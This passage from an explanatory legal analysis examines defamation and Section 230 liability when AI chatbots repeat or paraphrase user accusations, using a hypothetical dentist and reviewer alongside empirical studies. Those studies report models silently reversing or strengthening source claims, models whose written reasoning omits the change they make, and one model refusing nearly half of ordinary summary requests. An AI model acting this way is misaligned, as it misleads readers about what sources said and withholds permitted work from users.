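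A company that failed to act fairly promptly would be communicating a statement it knew was false or probably false, which could also satisfy the actual malice standard. A company that took reasonable steps would not be liable for knowing defamation, even if its filter missed some versions of the statement. Volokh treats negligence as a separate issue.

The filter has to recognise the same accusation in different words. Suppose the table contains "Dr. Reed reuses needles". A simple search for that sentence would miss "Dr. Reed doesn't change needles between patients". A filter that blocked every mention of Dr. Reed and needles would also remove "The dental board found that Dr. Reed does not reuse needles", which Dr. Reed would want people to read. It might also remove statements about other dentists called Reed.

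Volokh accepts that a filter would sometimes block too much and sometimes too little, but expects modern language software to do a reasonable job. He argues that if a company can build a model that nearly reaches the 90th percentile on the bar exam, it should have to prove that it cannot check for one accusation about one person. Binns and Edwards, however, think that name-based filters will probably fail and that OpenAI would struggle to guarantee that offending words never recur. The judge in *Designtechnica* made a similar point about Google, which could block a particular web address but could not ensure that the words never appeared again.

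These objections matter less if the law requires only reasonable steps. Some users could get around a filter by rephrasing their requests, but Volokh points out that few would bother, and that those who did would probably know not to trust the answer.

False complaints are a more serious problem. A dentist who does reuse needles could send the same notice as Dr. Reed, and the company could not easily tell the two apart. Wilkinson's warning about free complaints also applies, since the company loses little by blocking a true accusation.

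Volokh's partial answer is to exempt genuine disputes. If the system accurately reports an allegation from a credible source, and the person accused denies it, the company should not have to investigate who is right. The proposal therefore works better for invented output than for repeated claims. An employee can check within minutes whether the disciplinary record in output D exists, but cannot find out from an office computer whether a dentist reuses needles. Ana's review falls between Volokh's two examples, because it is a real allegation but its author only "heard" it and may be anonymous.

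*AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law*, from the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, proposes a rule that would exempt companies from liability for most echoes of what users said. A company would be liable only after a notice that identified the exact prompt and output, and only for a claim that nobody could trace to an existing source. If a user supplied the accusation, the user would be the speaker. This rule is simple to apply when Ana reads her own words in output A, but harder to justify when a company keeps repeating her review to strangers after receiving proof that it is false. Dr. Reed may also be unable to identify Ben's exact prompt, because Ben's conversation is private.

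A company can sometimes stop its AI system from repeating a claim more easily than from inventing one. For example, it can remove Ana's review from the collection the system searches. But copies may remain on other websites, and another user may type the same rumour. A filter that caught every repetition would also interfere with legitimate uses, such as helping Ana write to the dental board.

### Output E before and after a complaint

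If Section 230 does not apply and a court treats the company as a distributor, the company is probably not liable for repeating Ana's review to Ben before Dr. Reed complains. Its managers know that some reviews are false, but *Cubby* required knowledge of the particular statements. The result is less certain if the company's software had flagged the review as an accusation of professional misconduct. Dr. Reed could argue that the flag gave the company reason to know, but it would show only that the review was damaging, not that it was false.

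Suppose Dr. Reed sends the company a copy of the review and a recent inspection report that contradicts it. The company then has reason to know the review is false, and it risks liability if it keeps giving the same answer after it has had a fair chance to investigate. A bare denial would be weaker evidence, since guilty people also deny accusations. If a separate deployer runs the chatbot, it matters who received the complaint. A developer that has never seen it does not have the deployer's knowledge and may have no access to the reviews.

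Dr. Reed would recover only for answers given after the complaint. If Ben asked about Dr. Reed a week before the complaint and another patient asked a month after it, only the second answer could make the company liable as a distributor. The claimant in the English case *Godfrey v Demon* (1999) likewise sought damages only for the period after the internet provider knew that a posting was defamatory.

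If the court instead treats the company as a publisher, Dr. Reed can also sue over the answer to Ben, but has to show that the company was negligent before anyone complained. The complaint would still help Dr. Reed sue over later answers. Volokh (2021), in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, found that courts had not settled whether a blameless publisher must remove an old article after learning that it is false. That question mostly doesn't arise with a chatbot, because it generates a new answer for each patient, and the company already has Dr. Reed's letter when the chatbot generates the later ones.

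If Section 230 does cover output E and the court follows *Zeran*, the complaint makes no difference. The company could read the inspection report, leave the review in its collection and keep repeating it, and Dr. Reed could sue only Ana.

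## When does a paraphrase become a new statement?

A paraphrase becomes a new statement when it changes the meaning of the original in a way that affects somebody's reputation. American courts worked out this test in cases about journalists who misquoted the people they interviewed. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991).

Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after he set out his own theories about Freud in a lecture. The journalist Janet Malcolm interviewed him for an article that The New Yorker published in 1983. The article contained long passages in quotation marks, and Masson sued over six of them. None of the six appeared word for word in the more than 40 hours of tape recordings.

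One passage quoted Masson as saying that two senior colleagues had treated him like "an intellectual gigolo", whose company they enjoyed only in private. On the tape, he had called himself "a private asset but a public liability" who was too junior for them to be seen with. In another passage, Malcolm had mainly cut words. Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, had asked Masson to keep quiet about his dismissal. The article quoted Eissler as saying that silence was the honourable thing, and Masson as replying that Eissler had the wrong man. It left out Eissler's suggestion, on the tape, that Masson would save face and might get his job back. Without those words, Masson seemed to be refusing to act honourably.

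Masson argued that any deliberate change to a quotation, apart from corrections of grammar or syntax, should count as a knowing falsehood. The Court disagreed, because journalists often work from notes and have to tidy up what people say. But it also rejected the appeals court's rule, which protected an altered quotation if it was a "rational interpretation" of the speaker's words. Writers may interpret an ambiguous source in their own words, but readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are the speaker's.

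The Court held that a deliberate alteration amounts to knowing falsity only if it causes "a material change in the meaning". Five of the six passages differed enough from the tapes for a jury to consider them. The sixth concerned Masson's reason for changing his middle name. The article quoted him as saying "it sounded better", but on the tape he said he "just liked it". The Court thought this difference was immaterial.

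A plaintiff can show a material change and still lose. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in the second trial found that some of the quotations were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not been reckless. Masson lost because, as a public figure, he also had to prove recklessness.

### The gist or sting of a summary

Courts apply the same idea to summaries, which have no quotation marks. Under the common law, minor errors do not make a statement false if "the substance, the gist, the sting" of it is true. A court asks whether the statement would affect a reader differently from the truth. A summary that says a dental board suspended a dentist for ten days instead of nine has the same sting, but saying the board fined the dentist for unsafe treatment changes the sting if the fine was for late paperwork.

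A court compares different things depending on who is suing. Masson sued over words that Malcolm attributed to him, so the Court compared the article with the tapes. Dr. Reed would sue over an accusation, so a court would compare the output with how Dr. Reed treats patients.

To decide who is responsible for the accusation, the court also has to compare the output with what Ana typed. If the damaging part of the accusation was already in her message, the company has repeated her statement. If the system added it, the company can't attribute it to Ana.

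Under the republication rule, the company may be liable in either case. But the difference affects its defences, because the fair report privilege, the protection for rumours reported as rumours and the wire service defence all depend on repeating the original accurately. Section 230 has a separate test for edits. The difference also matters to Ana, who should not have to answer for an accusation she never made. She might have her own claim, like Masson's, if the system quotes her as saying something damaging that she didn't say.

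### Changes that create a new assertion

The two tests suggest several changes to look for when a system restates what a user wrote. The examples below are invented.

| Change | What the user supplied | What the system wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a hedge | "I heard Dr. Reed reuses needles." | "Dr. Reed reuses needles." |
| Turning an allegation into a fact | "A patient has accused Dr. Reed of reusing a needle." | "Dr. Reed reused a needle on a patient." |
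| Turning one incident into a habit | "Dr. Reed reused a needle on me once." | "Dr. Reed reuses needles." |
| Merging two people | A review of Dr. Reed and a news story about the suspension of another dentist called Reed | "Dr. Reed, who was suspended last year, has poor reviews." |
| Adding detail | "Dr. Reed reuses needles." | "Dr. Reed reuses needles to save money." |
| Removing or changing the source | "My neighbour says Dr. Reed reuses needles." | "Patients report that Dr. Reed reuses needles." |
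| Adding an endorsement | "Dr. Reed reuses needles." | "You are right to warn people about Dr. Reed." |

Researchers who evaluate AI summaries already check for several of these changes. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) covers summaries that drop words such as "may" or "appears to", state a tentative claim as certain, or present one source's claim as a broader consensus.

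Only some of the changes on the list are material. The accusation is no worse if the system adds that Dr. Reed is a local dentist, but if it adds "to save money", it accuses Dr. Reed of endangering patients for profit. Replacing one neighbour with several patients is also serious, because readers are more likely to believe an accusation that several people have made independently. Merging two people is the clearest example of a material change, since nobody accused this Dr. Reed of whatever led to the suspension.

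A system can also weaken an accusation. "Ana falsely claims that Dr. Reed reuses needles" protects Dr. Reed but suggests that Ana is lying. If Ana honestly passed on what she heard, she, rather than Dr. Reed, now has reason to complain about the wording.

Output A quotes Ana's sentence exactly, so it adds nothing. But *Masson* suggests that putting "Dr. Reed reuses needles" in quotation marks and attributing it to Ana would be harder to defend than a paraphrase, because readers would take the quotation as her exact words.

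Whether Output B is a new statement depends on how the system polishes the sentence. "I've heard that Dr. Reed reuses needles, which worries me" keeps the rumour as a rumour. But reviews usually describe the writer's own experience, so a system that imitates the form might produce "I was shocked to see Dr. Reed reuse a needle", which presents Ana as an eyewitness. The system would have created the new assertion, but Ana would also be making it if she read the draft and posted it.

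Output C drops the hedge, and the company can reasonably argue that this makes no difference. Under the repetition rule, the law treats a hearsay statement like a direct one, so the sting of "I heard Dr. Reed reuses needles" is already that Dr. Reed reuses needles. This argument is strong if the only issue is whether the words defame Dr. Reed, but weaker if the issue is who said what. A reader who sees "I heard" knows that the writer has no first-hand knowledge and can discount the claim. Output C gives no such warning, so the system has added certainty to the accusation it repeats from Ana.

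Output D adds a disciplinary record, which is a new and more damaging factual claim. Ana reported a rumour, while the record implies that an official body investigated and reached a conclusion. The same thing happened in *Walters v. OpenAI*, where ChatGPT said a court complaint contained an embezzlement accusation that was not in it. If output D also repeats Ana's rumour accurately, a court could treat the rumour as Ana's statement and the record as the company's.

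### How often models drop hedges and widen claims

AI systems often make some of these changes. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether models preserve a doctor's uncertainty, as in "possible pneumonia". They collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 conditions or findings, each marked with how certain the writer was. Three models, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, summarised the documents for other clinicians and rewrote them in plain language for patients.

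Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time, and they rewrote roughly two in five of the marked statements as definite. Telling the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain did not fully prevent this. The figures are approximate because a rule-based program marked the documents, and reviewers judged only 82% of a sample of its marks correct. Changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" is very close to changing "I heard Dr. Reed reuses needles" to output C.

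Informal hedges may be especially easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined AI-shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Shortening mainly removed conversational expressions of doubt, while more formal ones tended to survive. If the same pattern holds in English, Ana's "I heard" would be dropped more often than a lawyer's "allegedly", and ordinary users would lose their hedges more often than professionals.

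Summaries can also turn a limited finding into a general one. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes: dropping the limits on who a finding applied to, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. For example, one paper reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with fewer.

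In one part of the study, the models summarised the abstracts of 100 medical papers. Only 20 of the abstracts drew a general conclusion. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, general conclusions appeared in 89 of the summaries by LLaMA 3.3 70B, 65 by ChatGPT-4o, 46 by DeepSeek, 41 by ChatGPT-4.5, 40 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the whole study, the increases for the Claude models were not statistically significant.

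People also overstate research, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared some of the models with experts who summarise medical papers for doctors. The odds of a general conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. But those experts were writing for other specialists, and a press officer or tabloid reporter might overstate findings more than they did.

Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies sometimes backfired. When the researchers added this instruction, the number of general conclusions rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company cannot safely assume that such an instruction in its system prompt will solve the problem.

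These results cover models available up to March 2025. A general conclusion is not always wrong, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence in each paper justified one. If a patient says that Dr. Reed reused a needle once, an AI system that summarizes this in the present tense accuses Dr. Reed of doing it regularly. A single incident is much weaker evidence of a dentist's habits than a clinical trial is of a drug's effects.

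### When a model disagrees with the user

A second group of experiments uses claims that conflict with what a model learned in training. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT* describes a 2025 study in Nature Machine Intelligence, in which Suzgun and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The newest models were more than 90% reliable at judging whether a statement was true, but had trouble recognising that a user believed something false.

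*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) extended the study to ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. A typical question is "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true, but the models' accuracy was on average 28 percentage points lower when X was false.

The wording of the belief made a large difference. The gap grew to 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and reversed for "I seriously doubt", where the models did 14 points better on false claims. Nguyen and Salim also found a large gap for "was told" and "read online", the group of phrases closest to Ana's "I heard".

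The models appeared to be checking whether the user's claim was true instead of answering the question. When Nguyen and Salim told them not to check facts, accuracy on false beliefs introduced by phrases such as "I believe" and "I think" rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. The mistake is therefore that the models fail to record that the user made the claim, not that they accept it as fact.

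A summary can contain the same mistake. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim. In one version, the claim agreed with what models generally treat as true, and in the other it conflicted with it. The researchers asked 22 versions of models from eight families to summarise the documents. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer, and calculated:

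FaithGap = faithful summaries of agreeing documents (%) − faithful summaries of conflicting documents (%)

When asked directly for a summary, every model summarized agreeing documents faithfully more often than conflicting ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with faithful summaries of about 99% of agreeing documents and 66.7% of conflicting ones.

The unfaithful summaries differed in ways that would matter to a court. Some replaced "confirmed" with "claims", and others added words such as "falsely" or "debunked" that were not in the source. The most serious ones reversed the source's claim without telling the reader. On documents about safety-related topics such as health misinformation, one version of the open-weight model Tulu-3 70B did this in 46.9% of its summaries of conflicting claims. An earlier version did so in 6.2%. The later version had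 gone through an additional training stage called direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to teach a model which kind to produce.

On the same topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed only 1.3% of the claims but declined to write a summary in 46.6% of cases. A refusal is unhelpful, but it doesn't attribute anything false to anyone, so the overall percentages overstate how often Claude made a new assertion.

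This problem is probably less common with accusations about private people. Zahraei and colleagues included political, historical and scientific topics on which a model has no settled answer, and at least 86.6% of each model's direct summaries on those topics were faithful. A model has probably learned nothing about Dr. Reed's needles that would lead it to reverse Ana's claim. The risk is greater for a famous person, because the model may have learned a conflicting account from thousands of news stories.

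### When a model builds on a false claim

Models often treat a false detail as true when nothing they have learned contradicts it. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease. They gave the cases to six models under three sets of conditions and counted how many of the 5,400 answers elaborated on the invented detail.

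The rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the models and conditions. A prompt designed to reduce the errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. A press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, titled *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, describes the added prompt as one line warning that the information might be inaccurate. Without that line, chatbots confidently explained conditions and treatments that don't exist.

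Omar, Agbareia and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025). The model accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, more than GPT-4o had. With a warning prompt, the rate was 7.67%. Newer models are therefore not automatically safer, but a deployer may be able to prevent many of these errors with a short instruction. That could matter in a negligence case, because failing to take an easy precaution is harder to excuse.

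In these tests, the models were helping with a medical case, which is different from restating what someone wrote. But users often include a claim in a request for help. If Ana asks what patients should do about Dr. Reed's needles, the system may answer that Dr. Reed has exposed them to hepatitis. Ana took the rumour for granted in her question, but the system would have added the reference to hepatitis.

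Professional wording may make a false claim harder to catch. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a larger 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, with 3.4 million prompts and 20 models. In that study, safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from invented ones written in familiar clinical language. If one system rewords Ana's rumour as "lapses in needle hygiene", another system that retrieves the review may be less likely to treat the claim as doubtful.

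A citation does not solve the problem. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search the web, points out that an answer can cite a page containing the claim and still drop an important qualifier or reverse its meaning. Ben could check what Ana wrote only if he followed the link to her review.

None of these experiments measured how often models alter accusations about named private individuals. Most used medical or scientific texts, where models have plenty of background knowledge and researchers can easily judge the answers. The results show that changes happen often enough for a court to take them seriously, but not who dropped the words "I heard" from a particular review.

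### Proving who added what

Suppose the posted review says "Dr. Reed reuses needles", without a hedge. Ana may have typed it that way. She may have typed "I heard" and the system removed it. Or the system may have kept "I heard" and Ana deleted it to make the review more convincing. The public would see the same sentence in all three cases, but the system made the claim more certain only in the second.

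A court therefore needs to see the prompt, any retrieved text and the output side by side. In *Masson*, tapes confirmed that Masson had said something very close to several of the passages he originally complained about, and those passages dropped out of the case. For the rest, Malcolm said that some conversations had taken place while her recorder was off, and that she had typed up her handwritten notes and thrown the originals away. Masson denied that she had taken any notes, and the Court left the dispute for a trial.

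For an AI system, the record has to include more than the user's last message, because a detail that seems invented may come from an earlier turn or an uploaded file. The deployer may also have used the system prompt to tell the model to write confidently or avoid hedges, in which case the deployer contributed to the change. For output B, the court also needs the draft the system gave Ana, to compare it with what she posted.

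Checking Output E requires a copy of the review as it was when the system retrieved it, because Ana may have edited or deleted it since. If she originally wrote "Dr. Reed reuses needles" and added "I heard" after a complaint, the current version would make an accurate quotation look like a distortion.

Running the prompt again is a poor substitute, because the same prompt can produce a different answer and the company may have changed the model or the documents it searches. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the models' tendency to overstate results was stable when they repeated their tests. Running the prompt many times could still show that a system often removes hedges, which might help Dr. Reed prove that the company was careless in designing it, but it could not prove that the system removed Ana's hedges.

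The reasoning that some models write before an answer is unreliable evidence of whether they changed a source's claim. Zahraei and colleagues examined this reasoning in cases where models had changed the claim. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss structure or style without mentioning whether the claim was true, and then change it. A court that found no sign of an alteration in the reasoning would still have to compare the output with the source to determine whether the system had copied faithfully.

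Several parties may each hold part of the evidence. Ana can see her conversation, but usually not the system prompt or the full text of the documents the system retrieved. The deployer may have those, while a developer whose model runs on another company's servers may have neither. Dr. Reed may have only a screenshot that leaves out the prompt, and would have to ask for the rest during the lawsuit. If Ana deleted the conversation and the deployer kept no copy, Ana and the company can each blame the other for the missing "I heard".

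## How does Section 230 decide whose information it is?

Section 230 attributes information to whoever was responsible for creating or developing it. A company that merely displays a user's false accusation has a defence if the person accused sues for defamation, but it loses that defence if it helped make the accusation unlawful.

Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Section 230(f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the information. Because of the words "in part", one statement can have several providers. If a chatbot adds a false detail to Ana's review, Ana and the company that runs the chatbot may both be providers of the result.

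A defendant has to show three things, which Judge Richardson (2022) set out in *Tyrone Henderson, Sr. v. The Source for Public Data, L.P* for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service. This means a service that gives several users access to a computer server, and courts have held that message boards and search engines qualify.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information. According to Richardson, a claim does this if it seeks to make the defendant liable for passing the information to others and objects to what the information contains.
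3. Another information content provider supplied the information.

A defamation claim usually meets Section 230's publishing requirement, because the plaintiff is suing the defendant for communicating a damaging statement. The parties therefore argue mostly about who supplied the information.

### Material contribution

The leading explanation of what it means to "develop" information comes from Chief Judge Kozinski's opinion in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. To join, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and give their preferences for a roommate on the same three points. They chose most of their answers from menus. Two fair housing groups sued, alleging that the site violated federal and state laws against housing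 discrimination.

The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the required questions, the profile pages that the site built from the answers, or the search and email systems that used the answers to hide listings. For example, a gay man would receive no email about a room whose owner had ruled out gay men. Users had picked the answers, but the site had written the questions, limited the choices and turned away anyone who refused to answer.

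The site kept its protection for a box called "Additional Comments", where it invited users to write a paragraph or two about themselves and the roommate they wanted. Some users wrote that they preferred white male roommates, and others that they were not looking for Black Muslims. The site had not suggested what the comments should contain, and it published them as written. The court held that a general invitation to write did not make the site responsible for what users wrote.

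Kozinski concluded that a website develops content when it contributes materially to what allegedly makes the content unlawful. A broader definition would cover almost anything a website does, including an ordinary search, and would leave nothing for Section 230 to protect. A definition that covered only content that comes entirely from the website would ignore the words "in part" in the statute.

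This test protects what courts call **neutral tools**, which people can use for lawful or unlawful purposes. For example, a search engine does not develop unlawful content when someone uses it to look for a "white roommate". Goldman has repeatedly criticised the phrase "neutral tools" as an oxymoron, and in his survey of recent decisions he treats its appearance as a sign that a court has erred.

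Kozinski also applied the test to editing. An editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message, removes obscenities or shortens it keeps the protection, as long as the changes have nothing to do with what makes the message unlawful. But if a user writes that a named person "did not steal the artwork" and the editor deletes "not", the editor loses the protection for turning an innocent message into a libel, even though every remaining word came from the user.

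Three judges dissented in part. Judge McKeown argued that Congress meant to protect the collecting, sorting and searching of other people's content, and that the majority's test offered websites "no bright lines". The majority answered that courts should resolve close cases in favour of the website.

A defendant that loses Section 230 protection can still win the lawsuit. The plaintiff still has to prove the underlying claim, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Roommates.com eventually won, because the Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that the housing laws did not apply to the choice of a roommate.

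### Selecting, endorsing and buying content

In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the editor of an email newsletter received a tip that falsely described a woman's artworks as stolen. The editor made small changes, added a short introduction and sent the tip to subscribers. The Ninth Circuit held that minor changes to spelling, grammar and length did not make the editor a provider of the accusation. However, it sent the case back to the trial court to determine whether the tipster had offered the message for publication. Judge Kozinski later explained that an editor who publishes something the writer did not submit for publication has made the decision to publish it, and can lose Section 230's protection.

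In October 2025, the Ninth Circuit overruled *Batzel*'s holding on early appeals under a California law against suits that target speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Refuses to Hear Early Appeal in Speech Rights Case* (2025). The ruling did not concern *Batzel*'s treatment of Section 230.

Whether the writer offered the words for publication matters for echoes because people type things into chatbots that they do not expect anyone else to read. Ana posted her review for strangers, so a company that repeats it can at least argue that she offered it to the public. That argument would be much weaker if the company took the same sentence from her private conversation and showed it to Ben.

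Endorsing an accusation is different from helping to create it. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), users of a gossip website posted accusations about a teacher, and the site's operator chose which posts to publish and added mocking comments. The Sixth Circuit held that approving of the accusations did not make the operator responsible for them. Midpage's *Tyrone Henderson, Sr. v. The Source for Public Data, L.P* (2022), a case digest, describes *Jones* as distinguishing between contributing to the content overall and contributing to its unlawful part. If a chatbot repeats Ana's accusation and adds "You are right to warn people about Dr. Reed", *Jones* suggests that the accusation remains Ana's. The company would still be responsible for anything defamatory in its own addition.

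A company can also develop information without changing a word of it. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a website sold details from people's telephone records, which it had paid outside researchers to obtain. The Tenth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the website, because the unlawful part was the disclosure of confidential records and the website had caused that by commissioning them. By the same reasoning, a company that paid people to supply damaging rumours about dentists could not avoid responsibility by quoting the rumours accurately.

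### When software transforms what others supplied

In the cases closest to an AI echo, people supplied the material but software determined how readers saw it.

***Carafano v. Metrosplash.com*** (2003) concerned a dating site that sorted users' answers into standard categories. An unknown prankster created a profile in the name of the actress Christianne Carafano. The profile included her home address and falsely implied that she was looking for casual sex. She received threatening calls and sued the site. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the site.

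In *Roommates.com*, Kozinski approved the result in *Carafano* but corrected its reasoning. *Carafano* had suggested that a dating site could never be liable for a profile, because a profile has no content until a user creates it. Kozinski rejected this because a company can take information from a user and still contribute to what makes it unlawful. The dating site kept its protection because its categories did nothing to make the prankster's message more defamatory. *Carafano* therefore supports the rule that a company may put users' answers into a standard format if the format does not add to the harm.

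In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a locksmith with a bad review argued that Yelp itself had created the business's star rating, which Yelp calculates by combining reviewers' scores. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Yelp because the rating came from users' scores.

A federal trial court in California distinguished *Kimzey* in *Niedziela v. Viator* (2025), one of the decisions in Goldman's survey. A falling branch had injured a woman on a tour she had booked through Viator, which had given the tour a "Badge of Excellence". The court reasoned that Yelp's stars did not express Yelp's own opinion, whereas the badge allegedly reflected Viator's assessment of the tour, so it allowed the argument that Viator had materially contributed to the listing.

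On this reasoning, a chatbot that tells Ben "three of ten reviewers mention needles" is counting what users wrote. If it concludes that "Dr. Reed has poor hygiene standards", it is arguably giving the company's own assessment.

The Congressional Research Service describes two trial court decisions about search suggestions, which software generates as someone types. Both courts held that Section 230 protected the search engines from claims that the suggestions were defamatory. They reasoned that a suggestion shows only that other people and websites have connected a name with a particular term. This reasoning is easier to accept for a list of search terms than for a full sentence, which readers are more likely to take as a statement of fact.

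In ***Marshall's Locksmith v. Google*** (2019), legitimate locksmiths complained that search engines' maps showed fraudulent competitors in places where those competitors had no shop. The search engines' software had taken the locations from the competitors' web pages and turned them into pins. Some pages gave a street address, but others gave only something vaguer, such as an area code, so their pins were more precise than the information on the page.

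The D.C. Circuit held that Section 230 protected the search engines in both situations because the location information came from the fraudulent locksmiths and the software treated honest and dishonest businesses alike. The decision suggests that a company keeps this protection when it converts information into another form, even with some false precision, if it uses the same method for everyone.

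In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched for his name on Google and found an excerpt that seemed to connect him with a case about indecency with a child. He was not involved in that case. His unrelated lawsuit came directly after it in a list of Texas decisions, and Google's excerpt had joined the end of that case's entry to the beginning of his.

In *O'Kroley*, the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court acknowledged that Google had made some automated edits, such as removing spaces and changing the font, but found that they did not materially contribute to the alleged defamation. The case supports protection for automatic excerpts even when they give readers a false impression.

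***Henderson v. Source for Public Data*** (2022), in which Richardson listed the three requirements, had a different result. Public Data bought or collected court records, reorganised them and sold access to the resulting database. The plaintiffs alleged that Public Data removed details of criminal charges and replaced them with its own brief summaries. One plaintiff, Robert McBride, did not get a job he applied for after the employer obtained a Public Data report with a misleading and incomplete account of his criminal history.

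The plaintiffs sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that sell background reports. Two of their claims alleged that Public Data lacked proper procedures for keeping its reports accurate. The Fourth Circuit allowed these claims to continue because, if the allegations were true, Public Data could itself be a provider of the inaccurate information. The other two claims concerned duties such as giving people copies of their own records, and the court held that these claims did not treat Public Data as a publisher.

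Goldman (2022), in *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230*, wrote that the Fourth Circuit's opinion did "extensive damage" to the statute. Goldman predicted that the resulting confusion would last until the Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google*, but the Court resolved that case in 2023 without interpreting Section 230.

### Where the cases conflict

*O'Kroley* and the Public Data case are hard to reconcile. In both, a company shortened court records in a way that allegedly gave a false impression of someone's connection with crime.

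The cases may have come out differently because Google's excerpt used only words from the original records, while Public Data allegedly wrote new summaries. If so, a system that extracts users' words would usually keep its protection, and one that paraphrases them would be at greater risk. But in Kozinski's example, an editor who deletes the word "not" loses protection despite using only the user's words. Neither Texas entry contained anything false about O'Kroley. The false connection appeared only when Google's software joined them, which looks like a material contribution under Kozinski's test.

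*Marshall's Locksmith* suggests another explanation, that courts should examine the method instead of the result. Google's map software treated every business the same way. However, Public Data presumably summarised everyone's records the same way too, and that did not protect it. The disagreement matters for a summariser that removes "I heard" from every review, because its method is neutral but each summary makes a claim more certain than the reviewer did.

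The Public Data case may have limited influence because the claims concerned credit reporting, where the law expects companies to take care over accuracy, and because the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. But the same words of Section 230 require that somebody else supplied the information in a defamation case, so Dr. Reed could still rely on the decision.

### Applying the test to Ana's words

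None of these companies used generative AI to write the disputed content. If courts apply the same test to chatbots, the result for Ana's sentence depends mainly on what the system changed.

Output A is Ana's information because the system added nothing to it.

For output B, correcting Ana's spelling and grammar would be like the editing in *Batzel*. Changing "I heard" to "I was shocked to see" would be closer to deleting "not", since it falsely presents her as an eyewitness. The company might reply that Ana made the final decision to post the review. Roommates.com similarly argued that users took the last step before their profiles appeared. Kozinski answered that starting a film does not make a projectionist its sole producer.

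Output C is a closer case. The company would use the repetition rule to argue that dropping "I heard" contributed nothing to the sentence's unlawfulness. It could cite *Marshall's Locksmith*, where the pins were also more definite than some of their sources. Dr. Reed would cite the Public Data case and argue that the summary made the accusation more believable. If a court finds the question close, it should favour the company under *Roommates.com*.

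The disciplinary record in output D did not come from Ana, so the company would have to identify somebody else who supplied it.

The company has a good claim to Section 230 protection for an exact quotation in output E if it obtained Ana's review from a public website. If output E paraphrases the review, the arguments about output C apply.

### Decisions about "shaping" content

Some courts have recently described the limits of Section 230 more loosely. In a January 2026 survey of about 30 decisions, Goldman objects to two that refer to "shaping" content.

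In *Chabot v. Frazier* (2025), a Texas politician's opponent republished a news article about him under a damaging headline. According to the politician, the opponent did this after hearing about errors in the article and after the broadcaster had corrected it. A Texas appeals court refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. It said in a footnote that the statute does not protect a defendant who "contributes to and shapes" the content.

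A federal trial court in California used almost the same phrase in *Riganian v. LiveRamp* (2025), but wrote that protection ends when the defendant "contributes to *or* shapes" the content. LiveRamp had allegedly compiled information about people into profiles for sale, and the court held that it was responsible, at least in part, for creating or developing those profiles.

Goldman calls the exception for shaping illogical. Taken literally, the LiveRamp wording would remove protection from an editor who shortens a letter. But *Roommates.com* expressly protects that kind of editing, and trial courts in California have to follow it. LiveRamp might also have lost under the older test, since it allegedly assembled the profiles itself. A paraphrase always shapes the original, so the LiveRamp wording could remove protection from an AI summary even if the system kept the meaning intact.

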